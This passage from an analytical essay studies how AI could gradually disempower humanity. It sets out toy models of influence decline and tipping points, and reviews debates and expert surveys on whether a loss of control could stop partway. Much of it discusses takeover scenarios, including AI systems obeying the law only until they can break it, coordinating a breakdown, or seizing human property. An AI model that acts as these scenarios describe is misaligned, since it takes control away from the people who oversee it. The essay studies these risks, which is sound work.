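One decline takes about 53 years and the other about 5, but both continue to zero. The slow one spends most of its time near the middle. At h = 0.5 people lose only half a percentage point a year, and their share takes almost nineteen years to fall from 55% to 45%. People who grew up in that period could easily think that humans and AI systems had reached a stable compromise.

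In this model, people can recover even from a low share. With a share of 0.15, they recover if p is 0.12 and lose everything if p is 0.13.

### What delay costs

The slow decline is easy to stop if people act early. When humans' share h is 0.5, cutting the pressure p from 0.26 to 0.24 reverses the decline, and the share rises to 0.6. The same cut fails once the share has fallen below 0.4, which is the threshold at p = 0.24. At the original pressure, the share takes about seventeen years to fall from 0.5 to 0.4, so people have that long to make the cut.

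If they miss that chance, they need to do more. Cutting p to 0.16 works until their share, h, falls to 0.2. At h = 0.1, p must fall below 0.09, about a third of its original level. Each response therefore has its own point of no return, which comes earlier for weaker responses. People could pass several of these points while they still had a third of the influence in the world.

A slow decline helps here, but only if people use the time it gives them. At p = 0.5, they would have to cut the pressure by at least half, and would have less than three years before their share fell below 0.4.

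Delay also makes recovery harder because of hysteresis, where undoing the most recent change isn't enough to restore a system. Suppose p starts at 0.16 and rises by 0.001 a year as AI improves. The stable level sinks gradually for ninety years and then disappears. Humans' share is about 0.59 that year and keeps falling slowly, taking another fifteen years to reach 0.50. Thirty years after the stable level disappears, the share is about 0.31 and p is 0.28. To start a recovery, people must then bring p below about 0.215, where it stood sixty-five years earlier.

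This delay is a familiar problem in the study of critical transitions. *Averting `Gravity'* (2026), a paper about debris in Earth's orbit, notes that when a system crosses this kind of threshold slowly, the quantities people can observe lag behind the change. In a slow decline, people who watched only their current share of influence would therefore learn of the danger late.

The example also assumes that pressure keeps rising. Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for taking uninterrupted AI progress for granted. He mentions, for example, a 2025 account in which Krook expects human autonomy to go into a "slow and irrevocable decline" until it reaches a tipping point. If progress stalled after eighty years in the toy model, p would stay at 0.24, and the decline would stop without anyone correcting it, leaving people with 60% of their influence.

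### How steeply correction weakens

The toy model ends in total loss because of an assumption about correction. Suppose instead that correction doesn't depend on how much influence people have left:

dh/dt = c(1 − h) − p·h.

With c at 1 again, humans' share settles at c/(c + p), which is 0.79 when the pressure p is 0.26 and 0.67 when it is 0.5. The share can settle at any level between 0 and 1, so outcomes in this model are graded, with no threshold. If the pressure disappears, people regain everything. The outcome can still be bad, since a pressure of 9 would leave them with a tenth of their influence.

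Whether a decline ends in total loss depends partly on how steeply people's ability to correct it shrinks as they lose influence. If correction is proportional to remaining influence, the gain becomes c·h(1 − h), and humans' share settles at 1 − p/c. It reaches zero only when p is at least as large as c. The next table compares the three versions, starting from a share of 0.8 except in the last column.

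| Correction | p = 0.16 | p = 0.26 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.16, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on influence | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Shrinks in proportion to it | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Shrinks more steeply | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three models, people keep between 80% and 86% of influence at a pressure of 0.16. They couldn't easily tell from that level alone which model applied, and would find out only when the pressure rose or a crisis struck.

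A model from an unrelated field supports a similar warning. *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (2026) describes a society in which some people cheat and taxes pay for the police, so more cheating means less tax and weaker policing. In the model, financing the police this way doesn't create a tipping point by itself. Hysteresis also requires a deterrent that changes people's incentives.

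A little steady correction can also make a large difference. Adding 0.01(1 − h) to the model with the tipping point represents an institution that returns 1% of people's lost influence to them every year, however weak they have become. The decline now stops at h = 0.5 when the pressure is 0.26, but at a pressure of 0.5 it continues to about 0.02, which most people would consider close to a total loss.

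The dispute over intermediate states therefore depends on whether, and how fast, people's ability to make corrections shrinks as they lose influence. Shulman's conclusion follows if that ability shrinks steeply and nothing else holds back the decline. If it shrinks only in proportion to their influence, or hardly at all, a slow decline is much more likely to stop partway.

### Published models of skill and power

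Several papers from 2025 and 2026 put parts of this process into equations. Most deal with human skill, which is narrower than influence but affects how well people can oversee AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human skill H and the share of tasks D that people delegate to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

People gain skill only by practicing the tasks they keep, and they forget how to do the tasks they delegate. They learn faster if they already have some skill, and the small constant ε allows someone with none to start learning again. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI's ability K exceeds their own, and when people around them delegate.

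K measures AI capability on a scale where 1 means expert human performance. When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states: people either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. Park and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 individuals. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85. They estimated from four benchmarks that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, though they treat such scores as upper bounds on real ability.

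Park and colleagues tested the model against school mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it accounts for about 95% of the variation. But they supplied each country's internet use as an input, so the fit doesn't test whether falling skill leads people to delegate more, which is the feedback the threshold depends on. Many other things also affect school results. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills fade, but that the threshold remains a hypothesis.

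They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. With ε at 0.01, their equation implies that people who gave up AI completely would take about 4.6/α years to go from no skill to half, where α is the learning rate. The value of α they fitted to the school results, 0.013, gives about 350 years if it is a yearly rate. At a rate of 0.1 a year, it would take 46 years. So the loss is irreversible in practice only if people relearn very slowly or keep delegating.

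Park and colleagues offer some hope of a warning, because systems near a tipping point often take longer to recover from small shocks. The toy model behaves this way too. People take about 1.4 years to regain half of their lost influence at a pressure of 0.16, almost 6 years at 0.24, and about 21 years at 0.249. Recovery times might therefore reveal a danger that the level of influence does not show, though nobody yet has a good measure of either.

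*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also finds two stable outcomes, one with high skill and one with low skill, separated by a single boundary. At any given level of skill, people who delegate more than a certain amount slide all the way to the low-skill outcome.

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), the middle can be either a threshold or a resting place. Using AI becomes less rewarding as more people do it, but working without AI also becomes less rewarding as people lose their skills. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose skilled work without AI is worth 1, and people would keep half their skill if everyone used AI. With invented values for AI, both of these cases balance when half the population uses it:

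- AI is worth 0.85, minus 0.2 times the share of people who use it. If slightly more than half use it, everyone ends up doing so. If slightly fewer do, everyone gives it up.
- AI is worth 1.15, minus 0.8 times the share of people who use it. People return to half from either direction.

In both cases people lose skill as they rely on AI, but only the first has a tipping point, because there the loss of skill outweighs the falling reward for using AI.

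*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is more pessimistic. It models an institution's capacity C to challenge AI recommendations:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused).

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates. In the main case, the institution passes a point of irreversibility within 15 to 20 years. Under other assumptions, this takes between 8 and 50 years. The usual safeguards, such as formal ways to contest decisions, only postpone it. The paper presents this as evidence that the outcome is robust.

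But the equation guarantees that ending, because nothing in it can raise C. An institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its capacity every year, and one that delegates less loses it more slowly. Changing the numbers can't produce a recovery. The paper's historical evidence is also shaky. The paper reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that the second figure was about 52% of all federal spending. That would make the entire federal budget about $177 billion, but it is several trillion.

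Total loss doesn't require a tipping point either. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans. In the paper, this fraction falls smoothly as AI does more of the work, and approaches zero as AI replaces human workers completely. If AI stopped taking over work halfway, people would keep the fraction they had at that point, so the severity depends on how far automation goes.

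*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human oversight of AI as unstable but does not conclude that it must collapse. When AI does the junior work, beginners lose the practice they need to become experts, so fewer people can check AI's work. Better tools could offset this by making that work easier to check.

### Evidence that reliance weakens correction

Several experiments cited by Park and colleagues suggest that people lose skills they need for correction. Students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on an exam they took without it. Doctors who had used AI for twelve weeks to look for growths in the bowel found 21% fewer when they worked alone. But students who got hints from AI instead of full answers did no worse than those who had never used it, so the loss seems to depend on how people use AI as well as how often.

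In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI systems for long periods wears down the judgement that supervisors need. A rule that a human must approve each decision could therefore slowly weaken the oversight it is meant to provide. They think better design could counteract this by giving supervisors practice and helping them think critically.

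This makes it more plausible that the capacity to correct mistakes shrinks as people rely on AI, but it doesn't show that the decline is steep enough to create a tipping point. The experiments measured individuals over weeks or months. A country can keep this capacity even if most of its citizens lose a skill, as long as enough specialists keep it and others listen to them. It can also lose the capacity while its citizens remain skilled, if their government no longer needs their consent.

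Timing matters most if correction weakens steeply. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds that a commitment device, an arrangement that binds the parties in advance, is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage over AI. But they will have lost little by then, so they may also be least willing to give anything up for one.

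## What could stop a decline part-way

Political resistance might slow a decline in some countries, and the decline could still stop after people have become too weak to resist. AI systems might leave people alone because attacking them isn't worthwhile, or because the systems care slightly about people. A wider collapse might also disable the AI systems.

### A world of human-run and AI-run states

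Carl Shulman thinks most partial losses of control are unstable, but he described one exception in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. In it, several powers are closely matched, and AI systems take over some of them before the others work out how to align their own. In his example, AI systems take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while humans keep control of Japan's AI systems and robot army. The AI-controlled and human-controlled states then both survive indefinitely.

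This can last only if the human-run states keep up with the others. Wei Dai gave a reason to doubt that they could: AI systems might merge or copy one another, so an economy run by AI would avoid many of the costs of getting people to work together. He imagined a country letting one AI system control its whole economy, which eventually allowed that system to overpower the rest of humanity.

Even a small disadvantage in growth compounds. Suppose an AI-run bloc and a human-run bloc start with equal output, and the AI-run bloc grows by 25% a year while the human-run one grows by 20%. After fifty years, the human-run bloc has about 11% of their combined output. After a hundred, it has less than 2%.

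A weaker state can still be safe if attacking it would do the attacker too much harm. Bales suggests that AI systems might leave Earth's resources to humans who had very destructive weapons and could still use them after being attacked. Humans might also ally with some AI systems against others. But the weapons would have to keep working against opponents whose technology was improving faster.

Japan has about 1.5% of the world's population. If it were the only country left under human control, its people would keep nearly everything, but almost everyone else would have lost control permanently. The balance of power that protected Japan would also prevent it from freeing anyone else.

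### AI systems that need property and law

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued in online debates that AI systems might respect human property because they rely on the same laws. He assumes that there are many AI systems and that none is stronger than all the others together. Trying to take over the world would then be risky, while honest work could make an AI system very rich. People would be easy to defeat, but they would pose so little threat that defeating them would achieve almost nothing. Barnett compares their position to that of a minimum-wage worker, whom Jeff Bezos has no reason to see as a threat to his power.

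People would still own things that AI systems might want. Barnett argues that stealing them would weaken the laws that also protect the AI systems. If a government confiscated the wealth of everyone over 80, younger people would worry about losing theirs when they reached that age. AI systems might have a similar reason not to steal from people, because newer models would eventually make them obsolete too.

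Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) uses similar reasoning to propose that AI systems should be able to earn wages and own property. Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would be secure afterwards. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that Russian industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, though Russia was also fighting a civil war.

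A simple calculation shows when theft would pay. Let h be the share of all property that humans own, and suppose AI systems would divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each system's wealth would then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Let q be the added chance that the system later loses everything because theft has become normal. On average, theft pays if

(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1,

which is the same as q < h. If humans own half of everything, theft pays unless it adds a risk of at least 50%. If they own 1%, a risk of 1% is enough to deter it. So this argument protects people best when they have little left to steal. It is a better reason to expect them to survive than to expect them to keep much influence.

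The added risk might be tiny, however. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, suggested that AI systems could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. A system that was still productive could then help rob humans without risking being robbed itself. Assadi replied that such a system would stop being useful one day, so it wouldn't want a rule that let others rob the useless.

His reply depends on old AI systems becoming useless as AI progresses, which might never happen if engineers could keep upgrading them. Assadi asked why engineers couldn't upgrade humans too. Filan thought humans would be harder to upgrade than AI systems, because engineers can record an AI system's training data and inspect all its artificial neurons.

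Barnett's critics argued that AI systems might obey the law only until they were strong enough to break it without punishment, and could then share the proceeds among themselves. By that time, the raw materials in a city might be worth more to them than the work of its inhabitants.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system becomes stronger than everyone else, or if AI systems can cooperate perfectly without property law. His clearest historical example of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where European colonists killed many of the inhabitants and removed the survivors to a penal colony. The two societies had met suddenly, with a huge gap in technology and no shared legal system.

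He therefore expects AI property rights to work better if takeoff is slow, because AI systems would spend years working alongside people and acquiring property under human law. This links a slow takeoff to a milder outcome, though it concerns the pace of AI progress, not of the decline itself. Shared property law would stop protecting people if AI systems later found it easy to switch to laws that covered only themselves.

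An argument based on trade holds for less time. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and misaligned AI systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does. Giving AI systems basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, could make peace more beneficial than attacking. But Assadi points out that their proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. Once human labour is worthless to them, that reason for peace disappears.

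People could also lose most of their influence without any theft, as the English landed aristocracy did. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) explains that factories earned higher returns than land and were much easier to expand. AI could reduce the influence of today's owners in the same way by creating new kinds of capital.

Secure property would also not help people who own none. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings might be unable to support themselves if AI took their jobs, and would then depend on the state to share out the wealth. A reader of *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, objected that the state would keep sharing wealth only while people had a lot of influence over it. The reader could find few or no examples of a group that lost all its economic power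 but kept its political power.

If the property argument works, owners might live comfortably for as long as AI systems rely on the law. But the owners would have no obvious way to regain control, and everyone else would depend on them or the state for help.

### AI systems that care slightly about people

AI systems might also spare people because they care about them a little. Paul Christiano and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares debated this in comments on a series of posts by Soares that includes *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and objected to treating those deaths as nearly certain.

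Christiano argued that humans care slightly about creatures too weak to help or harm them. He guessed that people would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want. An AI system could be a million times less kind and still spend a trillionth of its resources on humans. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that AI systems would be less kind than that, since they learn from human writing and training rewards them for seeming kind. He conceded that long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

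Soares doubted that an AI system that cared a little about people would care in the right way. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend it on helping them become creatures that understood friendship. An AI system might similarly prefer to change people into something it liked better, or it might grant their wishes so carelessly that most of them ruined themselves.

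Christiano replied that someone trying to help would normally notice if the recipients hated the idea, and would try something else. He didn't think a helper needed a perfect theory of human preferences to avoid killing everyone. Soares conceded a little, finding it more plausible that an AI system would keep existing people alive and alter them to suit itself. For many people, this would hardly be better than death.

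Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues against the idea that AI systems would spare Earth because doing so would take few of their resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he wouldn't send a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. Yudkowsky is right that AI systems would need some other motive to spare Earth, but Christiano's argument offers one. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, written soon afterwards, described the debate as unresolved.

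In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains might take a trillionth. An AI system that cared very little about people might still put them in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

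Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that AI systems would have some small reason to keep people alive and that this reason would be enough to protect most people from this expansion. It might not be enough if the systems were very impatient, were racing one another, or never acted on such a minor priority. It would also do little to protect people whose deaths made the takeover itself easier. He estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction.

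A small fraction of the universe is still a huge amount, so an AI system that always values more resources might not give it up to spare people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined a system that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars. But if 10²² stars are within reach, even a billionth of them is 10 trillion. This system would spare people only if doing so took less than about a quadrillionth of its resources. A system that soon stopped valuing extra stars would be much easier to satisfy.

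*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that being useless to AI might even protect people from mistreatment. Farm animals suffer because people profit from them, and the species most at risk of extinction are those that are costly to preserve. Very advanced AI systems would have no use for humans and could look after them using few resources. The post assumes these systems would care at least slightly about humans and could keep their values from drifting.

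A commenter called this outcome a very fragile equilibrium, because AI systems that valued people a little less would let them die out and ones that valued them a little more would share power. But the range in between may be wide. AI systems could give people a billionth of their resources or a hundredth, which is ten million times as much, and in both cases people might live well with hardly any say over the future. People couldn't take back the rest, because the AI systems would already have been overwhelmingly stronger when they spared them.

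### Influence-seeking systems with something to lose

Christiano's "bang" requires many influence-seeking AI systems to stop cooperating with human institutions at about the same time. Richard Ngo expected the most influential systems to prevent this because they had the most to lose. He compared the bang to every world leader launching a coup at once. Society might not recover from simultaneous coups, but they are unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate and trust one another to keep their promises afterwards.

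Wei Dai thought today's leaders hold back instead because most of them wouldn't gain much from a coup. AI systems might gain a lot, since they could seize human property during the chaos, or frightened people might give them more power to deal with it. They might also expect that, without a catastrophe, people would take back the influence they had lost.

Both arguments can be right about different systems. Suppose a breakdown would give each of ten AI systems a 10% chance of total control. A system that already had 40% of all influence would lose on average from a breakdown, while one with 2% would gain. Peace would then depend on whether the strong systems could restrain the weak ones.

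Ngo thought coordinating a breakdown would be difficult for AI systems as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. He listed other unknowns, such as whether attack would be easier than defence and how many powerful systems would be mostly aligned. He agreed that AI systems would probably be able to coordinate a catastrophe eventually if alignment stayed unsolved, but he mainly doubted that things would go badly in this particular way.

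A truce among AI systems would therefore prevent a violent breakdown without giving people their influence back. The truce might even depend on people not trying to regain that influence, since Dai thought AI systems could set off the catastrophe if they expected people to recover it. A truce could still give people time to solve alignment, but they would need a way to use the solution before the AI systems reacted.

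### A collapse that also disables the AI systems

AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs, so a collapse like Kasirzadeh's perfect storm might disable them as well. Survivors could then rebuild a society that people controlled.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed many times without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and that a failure in one region or industry can quickly spread everywhere. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

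This shows that a collapse could have a wide reach, but not that it would be irreversible. COVID-19 is an awkward example because the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic. Interdependence does make recovery harder in one way. When a single society collapsed in the past, its neighbours could trade with the survivors and preserve useful knowledge, but a global collapse might leave no such neighbours. To show that people could never recover, though, Kasirzadeh would need to explain what would stop them from rebuilding over centuries.

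AI systems that survive a collapse, like those in Christiano's bang, could be one obstacle. Whether they survive depends partly on when the collapse happens. If people still run the power stations and chip factories, a collapse might stop most AI systems within weeks. If robots can do that work and protect themselves, a collapse might disable human society and leave the AI systems running.

A slow handover to AI could remove a limit that might otherwise stop a decline part-way. Kasirzadeh contrasts a superintelligence with predators, whose numbers fall when their prey becomes scarce. AI systems that depend on human workers have a similar limit, because they can't destroy human society without harming themselves. The longer the decline continues, the more time companies have to end that dependence by automating repairs and supply chains.

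A collapse that disabled the AI systems would be recoverable in the sense that survivors could regain control. It could still kill billions of people, and the survivors' descendants might build AI again and face the same pressures to depend on it.

### When only a few people keep their power

A small group of people could use obedient AI systems to take power from everyone else. Bales mentions this possibility but concentrates on AI systems that seize power themselves. His analysis is still useful because he asks when one party's power comes at another's expense.

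He distinguishes power over others from the power to do things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But someone can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may get rich while many other people get healthier. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about the power to do things, because its premise is that resources and technology help with almost any goal. It doesn't directly follow that people will have less power.

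AI systems might still seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that this requires a middle level of ability, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". Weak systems couldn't control people, and extremely strong ones might not need their labour or be threatened by their interference. Force would also have to work better than trade. War is risky even for the stronger side, and AI systems might get what they want by paying people.

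Extremely strong systems could also harm people without controlling them, by taking resources that people need. Bales thinks this depends largely on how ambitious the systems' goals are. A system that only has to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs very little, while a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more. Even if their goals were ambitious, AI systems with some concern for people might take most of the galaxy and leave Earth to humans. People could live good lives there without having any say in what happened elsewhere.

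None of this reassures people who live under a small group of human rulers. Even if the rulers' AI systems had no ambitions of their own, the rulers would. They would also have power over everyone else, and that kind of power always leaves someone worse off. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI would make people who are already powerful more effective and harder to remove.

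A figure for humanity's share of control can hide this kind of loss, and so can Bales's idea of disenfranchisement. He counts humanity as disenfranchised only if humans no longer shape civilisation, and even a single dictator's decisions would count as human influence. If a thousand people controlled all the AI systems, humanity would not be disenfranchised by that standard, though nearly everyone would have lost all their influence.

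Everyone could survive under such rulers, or the rulers could let most people die. Ordinary people might have no way to remove them, as in the "Secret lock-in" described earlier. The rulers or their successors could still give power back. That makes the loss easier to reverse than a takeover by indifferent AI systems, but only if the people who benefit from it choose to.

### Which losses people could undo

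| What stops the decline | What it needs | What people keep | Whether they could regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some states stay under human control | Closely matched powers, some of which solve alignment in time | Control of those states | Probably not in the AI-run states |
| AI systems uphold property and law | Many AI systems that need the law and fear losing their own property | Their lives and property, if they have any | Probably not |
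| AI systems care slightly about people | Concern that lasts and outweighs the cost of sparing them | Their lives, perhaps in comfort | No |
| AI systems avoid a general breakdown | Strong systems that restrain weaker ones | Whatever influence they still have | Only if trying doesn't provoke a breakdown |
| A collapse disables the AI systems | AI systems that still depend on human workers | Survivors and a chance to rebuild | Yes, though the dead stay dead |
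| A few people keep control | AI systems that obey their owners | Almost everything for the few, and perhaps only their lives for the rest | Only if the rulers or their successors allow it |

Only the collapse clearly points to an outcome people could recover from, and it could kill billions. A truce among AI systems might give people time to recover, and rulers might give power back, but neither is assured. Property law and slight concern for people would mostly leave people alive but with a permanent loss. So would a world of human-run and AI-run states, at least for people in the AI-run ones.

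## What expert estimates say about pace and severity

No slow loss of control to AI has run its course, so nobody can count how often one stops partway. Expert estimates are the nearest substitute, but most cover either pace or severity, and very few connect the two.

### Slow and sudden routes to the same ending

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divide 100% among five scenarios and an "other" option. The 2021 comparison of takeover scenarios reports the average answers:

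| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Christiano's whimper | 18% |
| Christiano's bang | 16% |
| Sudden superintelligence | 16% |
| War or misuse (two scenarios) | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Experts gave Christiano's two slow scenarios together about twice the probability of the sudden one. But war, misuse and the "other" scenarios could be fast or slow, so slow catastrophes could account for anywhere from a third to more than four-fifths of the total probability.

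These averages also leave out a lot of disagreement among respondents. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents also had low confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey can be used to compare pace, but it doesn't cover partial outcomes because all respondents had to assume an existential catastrophe. This assumption excluded any loss that people later reverse.

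Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 possible futures, a slow loss of control leads to existential catastrophe in 34 and a sudden one does so in 16. If 340 of the futures contain a slow loss and 20 contain a sudden one, slow losses end in catastrophe 10% of the time and sudden ones 80%. If only 40 contain a slow loss instead of 340, slow losses end in catastrophe 85% of the time. Slowness would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe in the first case but not in the second, even though the survey answers would be the same in both.

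### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". The November 2026 paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still uses the 2023 answers for comparison.

AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results:

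| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

A researcher who answered 5% might have been thinking of extinction, or of a world where people live comfortably but have no say in how it is run. The word "permanent" also excludes losses that people could reverse.

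The third version, which asked about losing control of AI systems, got the highest answers. But losing control is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. We therefore can't conclude much from differences of a few percentage points between such questions.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question. Another common complaint is that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the complaint about who took part, but it doesn't address the complaint about framing.

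A smaller survey from February 2026 asked 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, all attending the same summit, to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence. Combining the two outcomes in one question hid the fact that respondents were answering different questions. The respondents were also a group that already took the risk seriously.

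### Five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad

AI Impacts also asked nearly all of its 2023 respondents a question that leaves room for a middle. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of 2,704 people:

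| Long-run effect | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than today | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

On average, respondents thought a moderately bad outcome was twice as likely as an extremely bad one. So most AI researchers don't seem to think that advanced AI must lead to either great success or disaster.

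This is weaker evidence for a partial loss of control than it looks, because a future could be bad overall due to inequality or disinformation while humans still controlled every AI system. Respondents might also put a future in which people were rich but powerless in any of the five rows, depending on how much they valued power.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that most of the "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, because the medians for the two questions are close. But the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and about 16% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Some respondents may have expected a permanent disempowerment that they wouldn't call extremely bad, though the different wording of the questions could also explain the gap.

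Some respondents also answered a question about takeoff. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so someone could check whether respondents who expect a fast takeoff also expect worse outcomes. This comparison would use the pace of AI progress, though, rather than the pace of a catastrophe.

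### Mass death without extinction

To find out whether experts expect a middle range, it helps to ask about two levels of severity separately. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament for 169 people, about half of them experts and half "superforecasters", who had good records of predicting world events. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives their median estimates for AI killing at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The tournament's medians for extinction were much lower:

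| By 2100 | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| First figure divided by the second | 4 | About 5 |

If every extinction also counted as a catastrophe of the first kind, disasters with survivors would account for about three-quarters of the experts' probability of mass death and about four-fifths of the superforecasters'. These shares are approximate, since the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Disasters with survivors also vary widely in severity, from the death of one person in ten to the death of nearly everyone.

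A range of death tolls doesn't show how much control the survivors keep. They might govern themselves, or AI systems might govern them. Outcome A, in which nobody dies but humans permanently lose 99% of their control, wouldn't count towards either figure.

The institute's next study suggests that people who worry more about AI expect a narrower middle. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics" spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing why they disagreed. The groups estimated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. As a check, they also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within five years:

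| Median forecast, by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60% of humans die within five years | 32% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's second figure is more than 60% of its first, while the sceptics' is 12%. Roughly speaking, the concerned participants expected that humanity would usually not recover from a disaster large enough to kill most people. The sceptics expected survivors to recover, or at least to avoid a deep and lasting collapse. This fits the earlier dispute over whether intermediate states are stable, but it shows only that each side's views are consistent, not which side is right.

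### A disagreement about dates

The same study contains the clearest evidence that an apparent disagreement about severity can be a disagreement about pace. The concerned group's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics'. The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The concerned group's median estimate was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

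The concerned group gave 2045 as the date when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics gave 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the sceptics spread their probability of a bad outcome over the whole thousand years, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100.

The sceptics expected the transition to come four centuries later, yet still thought it had a 30% chance of turning out very badly. But the broader question covers outcomes of very different severity, and the sceptics may have been thinking mainly of the milder ones. A late displacement could also happen quickly once it began, and the question about displacement didn't exclude a future in which people happily chose to follow AI advice.

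### Slow and rapid AI progress

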